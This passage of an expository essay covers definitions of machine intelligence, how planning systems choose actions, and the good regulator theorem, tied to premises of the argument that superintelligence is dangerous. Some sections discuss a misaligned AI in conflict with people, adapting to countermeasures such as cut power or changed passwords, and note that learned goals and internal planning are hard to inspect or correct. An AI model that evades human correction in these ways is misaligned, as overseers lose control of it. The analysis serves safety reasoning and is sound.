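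Fourati takes the average result for all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%. (He gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, while the original paper gives 57%.) The criticism of simple averages is fair, and Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated it. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. But the 24% depends on choices as much as the 57% does. If Fourati had used only values of p from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would have scored somewhere in the forties.

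### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think any such total is arbitrary. They accept the functional definition almost unchanged. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of both. They deny that this definition lets us measure intelligence on a single scale. Someone could list every kind of task, weight them all and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different number.

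Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Their main example is software that labels photographs. It can recognise objects under a huge range of conditions, yet researchers can make it label an image as something absurd by altering the image in ways no person would notice. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that the software was responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this explanation to some critics' conclusion that such systems understand nothing. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

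If this view is right, we can infer little about a system's other abilities from a ridiculous mistake or a brilliant IQ score. We also shouldn't expect machines to pass through a recognisably human stage before they become dangerous. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work this view builds on, warns that people who wait for that stage may be caught off guard.

Their paper also challenges premise 2, the claim that machines can become far more intelligent than people. They think systems that mix superhuman skills with serious gaps are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually everything. They argue that as long as machines are built differently from us, we'll probably remain better at some things. That seems plausible, but it leaves open which things. If people remained better at folding laundry but worse at engineering, strategy and persuasion, the argument about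 danger would be almost as strong. The objection substantially weakens the argument only if the gaps are in abilities that a conflict would depend on, or if one gap is enough to spoil plans that need many abilities at once.

### Intelligence as the ability to adapt

Binet himself thought of intelligence as judgement or good sense rather than as a rank, and he included "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". Many later definitions also include adaptation. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes one from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, in which adapting can mean changing ourselves, changing our environment or finding a new one. A person who changes her environment to suit her is achieving a goal, so adaptability in this broad sense overlaps with the functional definition.

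IQ and adaptability differ when "adapting" means learning. Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which depends on what someone could learn to do, regardless of what she can do now. Most IQ tests measure this poorly. A girl who has had little schooling may know few of the words on a vocabulary test and still learn new ones faster than her classmates. Psychologists have tried to address this with *dynamic testing*, in which the examiner gives feedback after each problem and observes how the candidate improves. These tests take longer, and the examiner has more opportunity to influence the result.

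How much learning matters in judging intelligence depends partly on how much time is allowed. Legg and Hutter note that someone who solves a hard problem at once may have seen it before, and that with unlimited time, trying every possible solution may be enough. They conclude that intelligence is about learning as quickly as the problem allows. Their formula reflects this because the agent always starts without knowing the rules.

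In 1995 the computer scientist Pei Wang defined intelligence as an agent's ability "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such an agent never knows enough to be certain of the best action and never has time to work everything out. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would not qualify as intelligent under this definition because it has unlimited computation.

Legg and Hutter think limits of this kind don't belong in a definition. If a rat had human-level abilities, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They seem to be right for the argument about danger, since a machine that can out-plan an army is just as much of a threat if it needs a warehouse full of processors. Wang's condition is more useful for understanding how minds work, since every real mind has to work with too little knowledge and time.

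### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet gave the idea of adaptability a mathematical form. He observes that a developer can make a system very good at one task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice, and the system can still be unable to do anything else. Chollet therefore treats skill as the output of intelligence, and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) expresses this efficiency as the speed of learning a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to learn it.

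Without its weighting terms, Chollet's formula is roughly:

Intelligence = average over tasks of (S × G) / (P + E)

- S is the level of skill the system reaches.
- G is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met.
- P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system had before it started.
- E is the relevant experience it gained while learning.

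Suppose Ana and Ben learn the same card game equally well, so S is 1 for both, and let G be 0.6. Ana has played many similar games (P = 0.5) and needs little practice (E = 0.1). Ben has hardly played cards before (P = 0.1) and needs twice as much practice (E = 0.2).

- Ana: 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 1
- Ben: 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2

Ana was ready to play sooner, but Ben made better use of what he had, so he counts as the more intelligent learner. Knowing that would not help predict who would win if they played for money that evening.

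The quantities are hard to measure outside an example. To compare a child with a machine, we would have to know how much evolution had built into the child's brain. Chollet expresses the terms in algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics Legg and Hutter used to define a quantity that no program can compute. He deals with part of the problem by limiting the comparison. He thinks general AI should start with knowledge similar to what humans start with and compete with them on a human range of tasks.

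*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all we mean by the word. Experience seems to matter too. For example, a surgeon with thirty years of practice may learn new techniques more slowly than her students and still be the one we'd want to operate.

Researchers have since produced tests in the spirit of Chollet's theory, including ARC-AGI-2, which tests reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Fourati points out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, closer to his figure of 24% than to the ordinary average. This only weakly supports his method, because percentages from different tests may not be comparable.

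### Adaptability in place of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should stop aiming for general intelligence. They think humans seem general to us only because we can't perceive our own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, but ordinary software beats him easily. On their view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

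Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but Hassabis and Musk were talking about what a brain could do without those limits, so the two sides are largely describing different things.

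Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem, and add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it divided that energy among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter had already replied to the first point in 2007. The theorem applies when every possible problem counts equally, but their formula gives simple environments more weight. The same reply weakens the argument about energy, since a system could concentrate on the environments that count most. Still, nobody can build a machine that gets the top score.

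They propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* in place of AGI. Such a system can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly the system picks up new skills. Unlike Chollet, they don't divide by prior knowledge, so Ana would score higher than Ben. They admit they haven't defined which tasks count as useful.

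They present this as a more modest goal than generality, because they expect progress to come from specialists. As they put it, the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. But a system that could learn to outdo people at any human task could learn to outdo them at weapons design and political persuasion. If someone built such a system, premise 2 would be close to true whether or not we called it general.

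### Six hard cases

The following cases pull the three notions apart.

| Case | Achieving goals | IQ | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very high, only in chess | No score | Close to none |
| Stock market | Predicts well, but has no clear goal | No score | Responds to news, learns no new trades |
| Child and adult | The adult is ahead for now | Equal if they rank equally among their peers | The child may be ahead |
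| Natural selection | Some, very slowly | No score | Very low for the experience it uses |
| Giant lookup table | As high as its entries allow | High | High by speed, very low by Chollet's measure |
| Quick learner with no aims | Nothing to observe until it has a goal | No score unless it has a reason to answer | High |

A chess engine such as Stockfish will checkmate almost any human opponent, but it does not improve by playing more games. It is intelligent in one narrow domain under the functional definition, but hardly intelligent at all under Woodrow's.

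People who accept the functional definition disagree about whether the stock market is intelligent. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares count it as intelligent because it predicts share prices well. It does so because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. McCarthy's definition requires the ability to achieve goals, and it isn't obvious that the market has any. Traders have goals, but different ones. For the argument about danger, the market is an example of a system that predicts well but does little to steer events toward a particular outcome.

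Whether a child or an adult is more intelligent depends on what we want to know. A ten-year-old and her father can both have an IQ of 120, because the test compares each of them with people their own age. He is much better at getting a mortgage or planning a journey, but she may well pick up a new language faster.

Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and immune systems without foreseeing anything. On Dennett's account of goals, we can treat it as if it were trying to spread genes, because this helps us predict, for example, that insects will become resistant to a pesticide. It works by trying enormous numbers of variations over many generations and keeping whatever reproduces. It eventually achieves a great deal, but it uses so much experience that it would score very low on Chollet's measure. Speed also matters under the functional definition if the goal has a deadline.

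The lookup table comes from the philosopher Ned Block. He imagined a machine that could hold a convincing conversation only because it stored a reply to everything anyone might say. Nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^300 sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block used the example to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. Legg and Hutter say they don't care how a machine gets its results. If the table contained a good action for every situation, it would succeed wherever a thinking machine would.

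The table also shows that speed of learning alone doesn't capture what Chollet has in mind. Its entries could cover what to do after each possible lesson, so from the outside it would seem to learn instantly. Chollet's formula would give it a very low score because everything it seemed to learn was there from the start.

A machine that could master any subject in an hour but had no goals would be highly intelligent by Woodrow's definition. Legg and Hutter allow that it might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. This is reassuring only until someone gives the machine a goal, since it would then become a very capable agent within an hour.

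### Which notion each premise needs

Premise 2 requires machines to be better than people at achieving goals. An IQ score can't express how much better they might be, and learning quickly is only one way for them to become better. A company could also build such a machine by training it for years on everything it will need.

Premise 3, that intelligence doesn't fix a system's goals, depends heavily on how we define intelligence. Anne Anastasi, a psychologist whom Legg and Hutter quote, defined it as the abilities required for "survival and advancement within a particular culture", which builds goals into the definition. If we used her definition, a machine would be less intelligent for being indifferent to its own survival and to our culture, even though its abilities were exactly the same, and premise 3 would be false by definition. Müller and Cannon's complaint about shifting meanings applies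 here too, so anyone arguing for premise 3 has to keep to the functional definition.

Premise 4, about harmful steps, concerns which actions would serve a goal, and neither IQ nor speed of learning tells us that.

Premise 5 is that something much better than people at choosing actions would prevail over them. Adaptability matters here as a means of prevailing, because a machine in conflict with people would have to cope with them changing their passwords, cutting its power and trying things it had never seen.

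Coping with something new doesn't always require learning, though. Stockfish regularly handles positions that have never occurred before by calculating what would follow from each move, without having to change itself. A system that had stopped learning but could still plan might deal with many countermeasures in the same way. It could also keep written notes, but Hendrycks and colleagues have doubts about such workarounds, which suggests that the system would do worse the longer a conflict lasted. A system that could neither learn nor plan would be much easier to stop, because people would only have to find a situation its training hadn't covered.

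Some kinds of harm don't require a long conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues list types of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic virus and one that can carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems. Either could do enormous damage without learning new skills. A system that never learns will repeat its mistakes, so people who discovered a weakness could exploit it repeatedly, if they were still able to after the first attack.

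## How a system selects an action: world model, candidate actions and predicted outcomes

A system that plans predicts where each possible action would lead before it takes one. People usually describe such a system as having a model of the world, a way to generate possible actions and a way to predict their outcomes. To select an action, it also needs *evaluation*, a way of ranking the predicted outcomes according to its goal. Without evaluation, a system could foresee exactly what would follow from every option and still have no reason to prefer any of them.

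### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the routing software in a delivery van has to choose a way across a river. The tunnel takes 10 minutes in flowing traffic and 40 in a jam. The ring road always takes 20.

The software first estimates the present state of the world. It can't observe the tunnel directly, but it has the base rate, which is a jam on one morning in five. Today a roadside sensor reports slow traffic, as it does on 90% of jammed mornings and 15% of clear ones. Over 100 mornings, the sensor would report slow traffic on 18 of the 20 jammed ones and 12 of the 80 clear ones. The chance of a jam today is therefore 18 in 30, or 60%.

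Engineers call this *filtering*. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a system can repeat it at every step by predicting how the state has probably changed and then correcting the prediction with the latest observation. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) notes that AI researchers use the term *world model* both for a system's record of how things are now and for whatever it uses to predict the effects of actions. Those predictions start from the record, so the record's accuracy limits how accurate they can be.

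Next, the software generates candidates. The tunnel and the ring road are the obvious ones. A third plan is to drive to the last junction before the tunnel, look at the entrance, and turn back to the ring road if there is a queue. That takes 10 minutes if the tunnel is clear and 24 if it isn't. The software then predicts the outcomes:

| Plan | Minutes if clear (40%) | Minutes if jammed (60%) | Average | Chance of arriving within 22 minutes |
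|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10 | 40 | 28 | 40% |
| Ring road | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Junction, then decide | 10 | 24 | 18.4 | 40% |

The junction plan is best if the goal is to keep the average journey short, but the ring road is best if the van is carrying blood that a hospital needs within 22 minutes. The beliefs are the same in both cases and only the goal differs, as with the two women choosing between the bus and the taxi.

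Suppose the system chooses the junction plan. At the junction it sees a queue, so it becomes nearly certain that there is a jam, and it chooses again. Control engineers call this *model predictive control*. The system plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result and makes a new plan.

### Why so much depends on the candidates

A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position. With 30 options at each of 10 steps, there are 30^10, or about 5.9 × 10^14, possible plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would take almost a week. If something narrowed each choice to three promising options, only 59,049 plans would be left, and the same computer would check them in less than a thousandth of a second.

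Narrowing the options can exclude the best plan, though. If each step of the best ten-step plan has a 95% chance of making the shortlist, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten do. More accurate predictions can't make up for this, because the system only predicts the outcomes of plans it has generated.

*CivWorldBench* (2026) gives some evidence that better candidates help. The researchers had language models advise an agent playing a strategy game. They used trial runs to pick plans from two sets, one with only plans the agent had written or revised by itself and a larger one that included the advisers' plans. They then scored the chosen plans on fresh runs, and choosing from the larger set improved the result by 2.36 points.

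### How errors build up over a long plan

Suppose a model predicts each step of a plan correctly with probability 0.99. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the plan, a 10-step plan works 90% of the time, but a 100-step plan works only 37% of the time (0.99^100). For the longer plan to work 90% of the time, the model would have to predict each step correctly with probability 0.999.

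The original model can do just as well if the system checks its progress and repairs nine errors out of ten, because only one step in a thousand then leaves a lasting error. Long plans therefore need correction along the way. Some errors can't be repaired, such as sending a large payment to the wrong account, so correction helps most when the early steps are easy to undo.

Another remedy is to predict in less detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) uses the example of a cook making crêpes. We can predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them and fry the batter, but not the exact path of the cook's hands for more than a moment. A system could plan the main stages first and then treat each stage as the goal of a shorter, more detailed plan.

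A flawed world model can do more damage when the system considers more plans. The system picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, but that plan may look best only because the model is wrong. Suppose the model wildly overrates one plan in a thousand. A system that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of including an overrated one. If it considers a thousand, the chance rises to about 63%, and the system will probably choose the overrated plan if there is one. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) calls this weakness *exploitability* and describes it as especially important when developers use a model to train a policy.

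### What goes wrong when one part is weak

The van would fail in a different way depending on which part was weak.

If the software ignored the sensor, it would estimate a 20% chance of a jam and expect the tunnel to take 16 minutes on average. Given only the two obvious routes, it would choose the tunnel. That would be a good choice if the estimate were right, but on mornings like this one the tunnel takes 28 minutes on average.

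If the system never generated the junction plan, it would take the ring road and arrive after 20 minutes, as predicted, so the outcome would give it no sign that it had missed a better plan.

Suppose instead that the journey really takes 35 minutes, not 24, when the van turns back at the junction. The junction plan then averages 25 minutes, which is slower than the ring road. The van would keep arriving later than predicted, so the software would at least have evidence that its model was wrong.

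Suppose the hospital needed the blood within 22 minutes, but the software minimised the average delivery time. Its predictions could be correct and the blood would still be late six times out of ten. Better sensors, more candidate actions and more accurate predictions would only help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The argument that superintelligence is dangerous is mostly about this kind of failure.

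A prediction can also go wrong by leaving out uncertainty. If the model reported only the average journey time of 18.4 minutes, the junction plan would look safe because that is well inside the deadline, but the journey never actually takes 18.4 minutes. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, describe a similar problem with images. A model trained to make a single prediction learns to predict the average of everything that might happen, which produces a blurry image.

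*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) finds that perception without prediction can make decisions worse, but prediction never has negative value, with or without perception. For example, a cyclist who sees a dog on the left of the path may swerve right and hit it because it was running to the right. If he hadn't noticed the dog, he would have ridden straight on and missed it.

The strategy game in *CivWorldBench* shows that an adviser can be better at some kinds of prediction and still be less helpful for making decisions. Of three advisers, the language model Kimi was better than Opus and Sol at forecasting which things usually occur together, but Opus and Sol appeared to improve the agent's decisions more. They were also better at working out what other players believed and what an action would change. In one case, the agent had treated a loss as certain when it was only likely under certain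 conditions. Opus corrected this and recommended spending the remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. But Sol once recommended raising taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the agent's research suffered.

### How real designs divide the work

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program based on *means-ends analysis*. It compared the present situation with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If that action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal. Newell and Simon's example was a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, and driving reduces distance, but the car won't start. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so he has to contact the shop. The father uses the goal to generate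 candidates, so he doesn't consider irrelevant actions such as repainting the car. But this method can get stuck when the best route leads away from the goal at first.

Early planning programs relied on world models that people wrote by hand. *Business World Model* (2026) describes Richard Sutton's later Dyna design (1991), which learned a model from experience and then trained on simulated experience.

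A chess engine has a perfect model of the board because the rules determine where every piece will be after any move. It can't predict the opponent's reply, so it assumes the strongest one. Suppose one move wins a bishop if the opponent replies badly but loses a rook if the opponent replies well, while another move keeps the game level at worst. The engine chooses the second. Once it has found the reply that loses the rook, it can stop examining the first move, since the opponent's other replies can't make that move any safer. It usually can't calculate to the end of the game, so it estimates how good the positions are where it stops.

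*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model instead of a perfect one. MuZero converts what it observes into a set of numbers and predicts how each possible move would change them. From them it estimates the immediate reward, the likely winner and which moves are worth trying next. Because it concentrates on moves that look promising, it simulates only 800 continuations before each move in board games, a tiny fraction of the possible plans. It played as well as AlphaZero, an earlier superhuman program that had been given the rules.

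MuZero's model is less reliable when judging unfamiliar ways of playing. *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) found that this limits how much planning can improve its play. MuZero's policy reduces the problem by steering the search towards moves that the model predicts more accurately.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, a system that learns from outcomes predicted by its world model. During training, an *actor* network chooses actions, the world model predicts the next 16 steps, and a *critic* network estimates the rewards that would come later. The actor is then adjusted to make actions with good predicted results more likely. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without looking ahead. Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all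 of them. Its developers believe it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to collect diamonds entirely from recorded data, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025).

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a design with six modules as a plan for future research. Perception estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes sequences of actions, and a world model predicts their results. A cost module measures the system's "discomfort", which the system is designed to keep low. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a *configurator* prepares the other modules for each task. Part of the cost is hard-wired, so training can't change it. The rest comes from a critic that learns to predict future discomfort. VentureBeat's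 article on the proposal describes a fast mode that goes straight from perception to action and a slower one that uses the world model.

*The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) looks for an agent structure that psychology, neuroscience, economics, control theory and AI could share. Sutton's agent has perception, a policy that selects actions immediately, a *value function* that estimates future reward, and a *transition model* that predicts the next state. It plans by simulating actions and adjusting the policy to favour those with good predicted results. Sutton says few agents have all four parts fully developed. He treats reward as a signal from outside the agent, whereas LeCun builds the cost into the agent.

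Some recent language-model agents describe candidate actions and their predicted outcomes in words before choosing one. An agent booking a flight might list three buttons it could click and describe what each would do. It could then reject "Buy" because it predicts that clicking it would purchase a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. Zhu describes web agents that use a separate model to predict such outcomes, and others that learn to predict and act with a single model. In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), an actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model simulates them and a critic scores the results.

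Researchers disagree about how well language models can do this. Zhu warns that ordinary training on text doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or long sequences of events. Sutton went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that mimicking what people say isn't really building a model of the world at all.

The designs differ in where their candidates come from, how they rank outcomes, and whether they look ahead before each action:

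| Design | Source of candidates | How it ranks outcomes | Does it look ahead before acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means-ends analysis | Actions that reduce a difference | Closeness to a stated goal | Yes |
| Chess engine | Legal moves | Estimated strength of the position | Yes |
| MuZero | Learned policy | Predicted reward and value | Yes, but it can play without doing so |
| Dreamer | Actor | Predicted reward and critic | Only in training |
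| LeCun's proposal | Actor | Hard-wired cost and critic | In its slower mode |
| Sutton's common model | Not a separate part | Reward and value function | Planning adjusts a policy that reacts |
| Language-model agent with a simulator | Language model | A critic or the model's own judgement | Yes |

### Looking ahead and reacting

Schrittwieser and colleagues had the trained MuZero play Atari video games with one simulation per move, so that it followed its policy without searching. It still played well, and more simulations improved its scores slightly, up to about 100 per move. In Go, extra search time helped much more. The researchers suggest that by the end of training, the policy had absorbed the benefits of search.

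An experienced driver changes gear without the deliberate thought a learner needs, and an AI system can similarly learn to act without explicitly looking ahead. Dreamer is an extreme case, because it looks ahead explicitly only during training. Zhu gives another example, Fast-WAM, which is trained both to predict video and to choose actions. It skips the predictions when it acts, yet performs about as well as models that keep making them.

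A system can also learn a policy by imitation. In *behaviour cloning*, developers train it to choose the actions that a demonstrator took. This method is simple, but Zhu points out that a small mistake can put the system in a situation the demonstrator never faced, where further mistakes are more likely. Copying also gives the system no direct way to improve on the demonstrator.

Under the functional definition, a system that searches and one that reacts are equally intelligent if they are equally good at achieving their goals. But they may differ in how quickly they adapt when something changes. If a new bridge opened, a driver who plans with an up-to-date map could use it on the first trip, while one who relies on habit might need time to learn the new route. Unfamiliar situations are therefore a better test of the difference than routine ones.

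A system that doesn't search openly may still plan internally. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of planning in systems trained without an explicit world model, and proves that under certain conditions a capable agent's policy must encode a world model. So we can't conclude that a system is unable to plan, or harmless, just because we can't see it comparing options.

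### Finding and changing the goal

An engineer could find the goal of the van's software by reading the rule that ranks the plans. If she replaced "shortest average journey" with "best chance of arriving within 22 minutes", the software would choose differently on the next trip, without any change to the map or the sensor. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* describes a similar advantage, which is that developers can add safety rules or penalties directly to the score.

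This becomes harder when other parts of the system are learned. LeCun's hard-wired cost would be open to inspection, but according to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, every module except the actor and the hard-wired cost is a trained neural network. A rule that assigned a high cost to human suffering would work only if perception and the world model represented suffering correctly. An inspector would also have to understand the critic's learned predictions and the configurator, which LeCun says may adjust the hard-wired cost so that the system behaves differently at different times.

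Changing the goal can require changing the world model too. Suppose MuZero's developers wanted it to keep its queen for as long as possible, even if it lost the game. Its internal numbers only have to help predict rewards, winners and good moves, not describe the board, so they might not represent the queen when she no longer affects who wins. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* makes the general point that a model's accuracy depends on the policies and values we want to use it for.

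A policy that only reacts may have no separate rule to read or replace. If someone changed Dreamer's reward after training and didn't train it further, it would behave as before, because its actor learned from the old reward and doesn't use the new one to choose actions.

An inspector could instead try to infer the goal from behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that existing methods can do this if we know the agent's policy and have a model of its world. But several goals may explain the same actions. A driver who always takes the ring road when the sensor reports slow traffic may care about the 22-minute deadline, or he may just dislike tunnels. If roadworks made the ring road take 30 minutes, we could tell which, because a driver who cared about the deadline would then risk the tunnel.

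Retraining has the same weakness as inspection. If developers rewarded the driver who dislikes tunnels for arriving on time, his behaviour would look perfect whenever the ring road was fast enough. They would need to include mornings when roadworks slowed the ring road to find out whether they had changed his goal.

Language-model agents write plans that inspectors can read, but the model that writes them is a trained policy, and its plans may leave out whatever determined its choice. A safety rule in the scoring step is also limited, because it can reject a harmful plan only if the simulator predicts the harm.

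## Whether achieving goals requires a world model

Dreamer can act without looking ahead, but it needed a world model during training. Some researchers think that a system can achieve goals without ever having one. This matters for the argument about danger because a system that needs a world model can only be as capable as its model allows. A system that doesn't need one might be able to achieve its goals even in a world too complicated to predict.

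The dispute is partly about what "world model" means. Zhu notes that people use the term for simulators, video generators and much else, and that we can even regard a policy as implicitly containing a world model. The weaker the definition we choose, the easier it is to prove that every capable system has a world model, and the less we learn from the proof.

### Brooks and the robot without a map

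In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. He thought intelligent behaviour could come from continuously sensing and acting, without any internal representation of the surroundings. For example, a robot crossing a room doesn't need a map of the chairs if it can sense each chair in time to steer around it. Sensing also lets the robot respond when someone moves a chair, which would make a stored map out of date.

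Very simple machines can behave as if they had goals. For example, a cart can have a light sensor on each side, wired so that more light makes the wheel on the opposite side turn faster. If a lamp is to the right, the left wheel speeds up and the cart turns towards the lamp. The cart will follow the lamp around a room, though nothing in it predicts where the lamp or the cart will be next.

Richens and colleagues reject Brooks's conclusion but concede that later progress has largely supported him. Developers have built agents that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model. The question is whether these agents have learned a world model anyway.

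One weakness of Brooks's view is that a robot can sense only what is there now. A robot at the top of a staircase can't see what would happen if it rolled forward, and finding out by trying could damage it. Its designer could add a reflex to back away from edges, but would have to foresee each danger and add a reflex for it. That is harder when the robot has many different goals, since it may need to avoid an edge on one errand and drop a parcel there on another.

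### Why the good regulator theorem shows less than its title

People who think that world models are necessary often cite the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity under control, as a thermostat does. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. They concluded that designing a regulator requires making a model of the system. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, other works have cited the paper more than 1,700 times, though people debate whether it shows what it claims.

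For Conant and Ashby, a regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a greenhouse stays at the right temperature in any weather as long as its heater is on medium. A heater stuck on medium is then a perfect regulator, and no regulator could be simpler. Its rule assigns a response to each state of the weather, always "medium", so it counts as a model of the weather in Conant and Ashby's sense, even though nobody could use the heater to find out whether it was raining.

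Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, the regulator must respond to the same state in the same way every time. Even this isn't true of every good regulator. If two heater settings worked equally well, a heater that chose between them at random would be just as successful as one that always chose the same setting, and Conant and Ashby exclude the random one only because it is needlessly complex.

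John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), writes that the original paper on the theorem may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports similar criticism that the original paper's definitions are loose and its proof doesn't clearly establish the main claim.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues offer a replacement that does cover every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it keeps things within an acceptable range forever, for example by keeping a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently as the agent receives new information.

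Their theorem applies even to a doorstop. We can say that it believes the door is in a position from which it will stay open, and that this belief never needs to change. A detective also has beliefs that fit the definition, but hers change as she questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's model is trivial and that we needn't take it seriously. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model.

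We can't infer much about what a capable machine has learned from a theorem that also applies to doorstops. To prove that an agent has a substantial world model, we have to assume it can do more than keep one thing steady.

### The theorem of Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can achieve many different goals on request. Its world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state the world is in. The next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, with probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions to choose from and never chooses at random.

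The simplest goals are to bring about some state now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal combines these into a sequence, such as "go to the kitchen, turn on the dishwasher, then return to the charger". The number of sub-goals in the sequence is its *depth*, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a broken machine, which takes several steps, or finds an engineer and reports the fault.

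The agent can be imperfect, but its *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.04 must achieve it at least 48% of the time (0.96 × 0.5). The theorem assumes that the agent stays within this limit for every goal up to depth n.

Given such an agent, we can work out approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, using nothing but the agent's policy. The error is at most:

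|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

- P is the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.
- P̂ is the estimate of P that we get from the policy.
- n is the greatest depth of goal the agent can handle, which must be more than 1.
- δ is the agent's failure rate.

These examples show how the limit on the error changes:

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
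|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 500 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 500 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 500 | 0.002 |

The agent in the third row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but it does so even on goals with 500 sub-goals. Its policy must therefore contain as much information about this transition as the policy of a nearly perfect agent limited to goals with 50 sub-goals, so an agent needs to know a lot about the world to have any real chance of completing a very long task.

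In the last row, the possible error is small but twice as large as the probability itself. An agent could treat an event that happens once in a thousand attempts as if it never happened and still meet the theorem's standard. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents need to know only the more common transitions, which is worrying if a rare one is disastrous.

### How choices between goals reveal probabilities

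The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose a robot has to deal with a sticky door that opens on 35% of its pushes. We want to learn that figure from the robot's behaviour. We ask it to achieve either of these goals:

- Press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Press the blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

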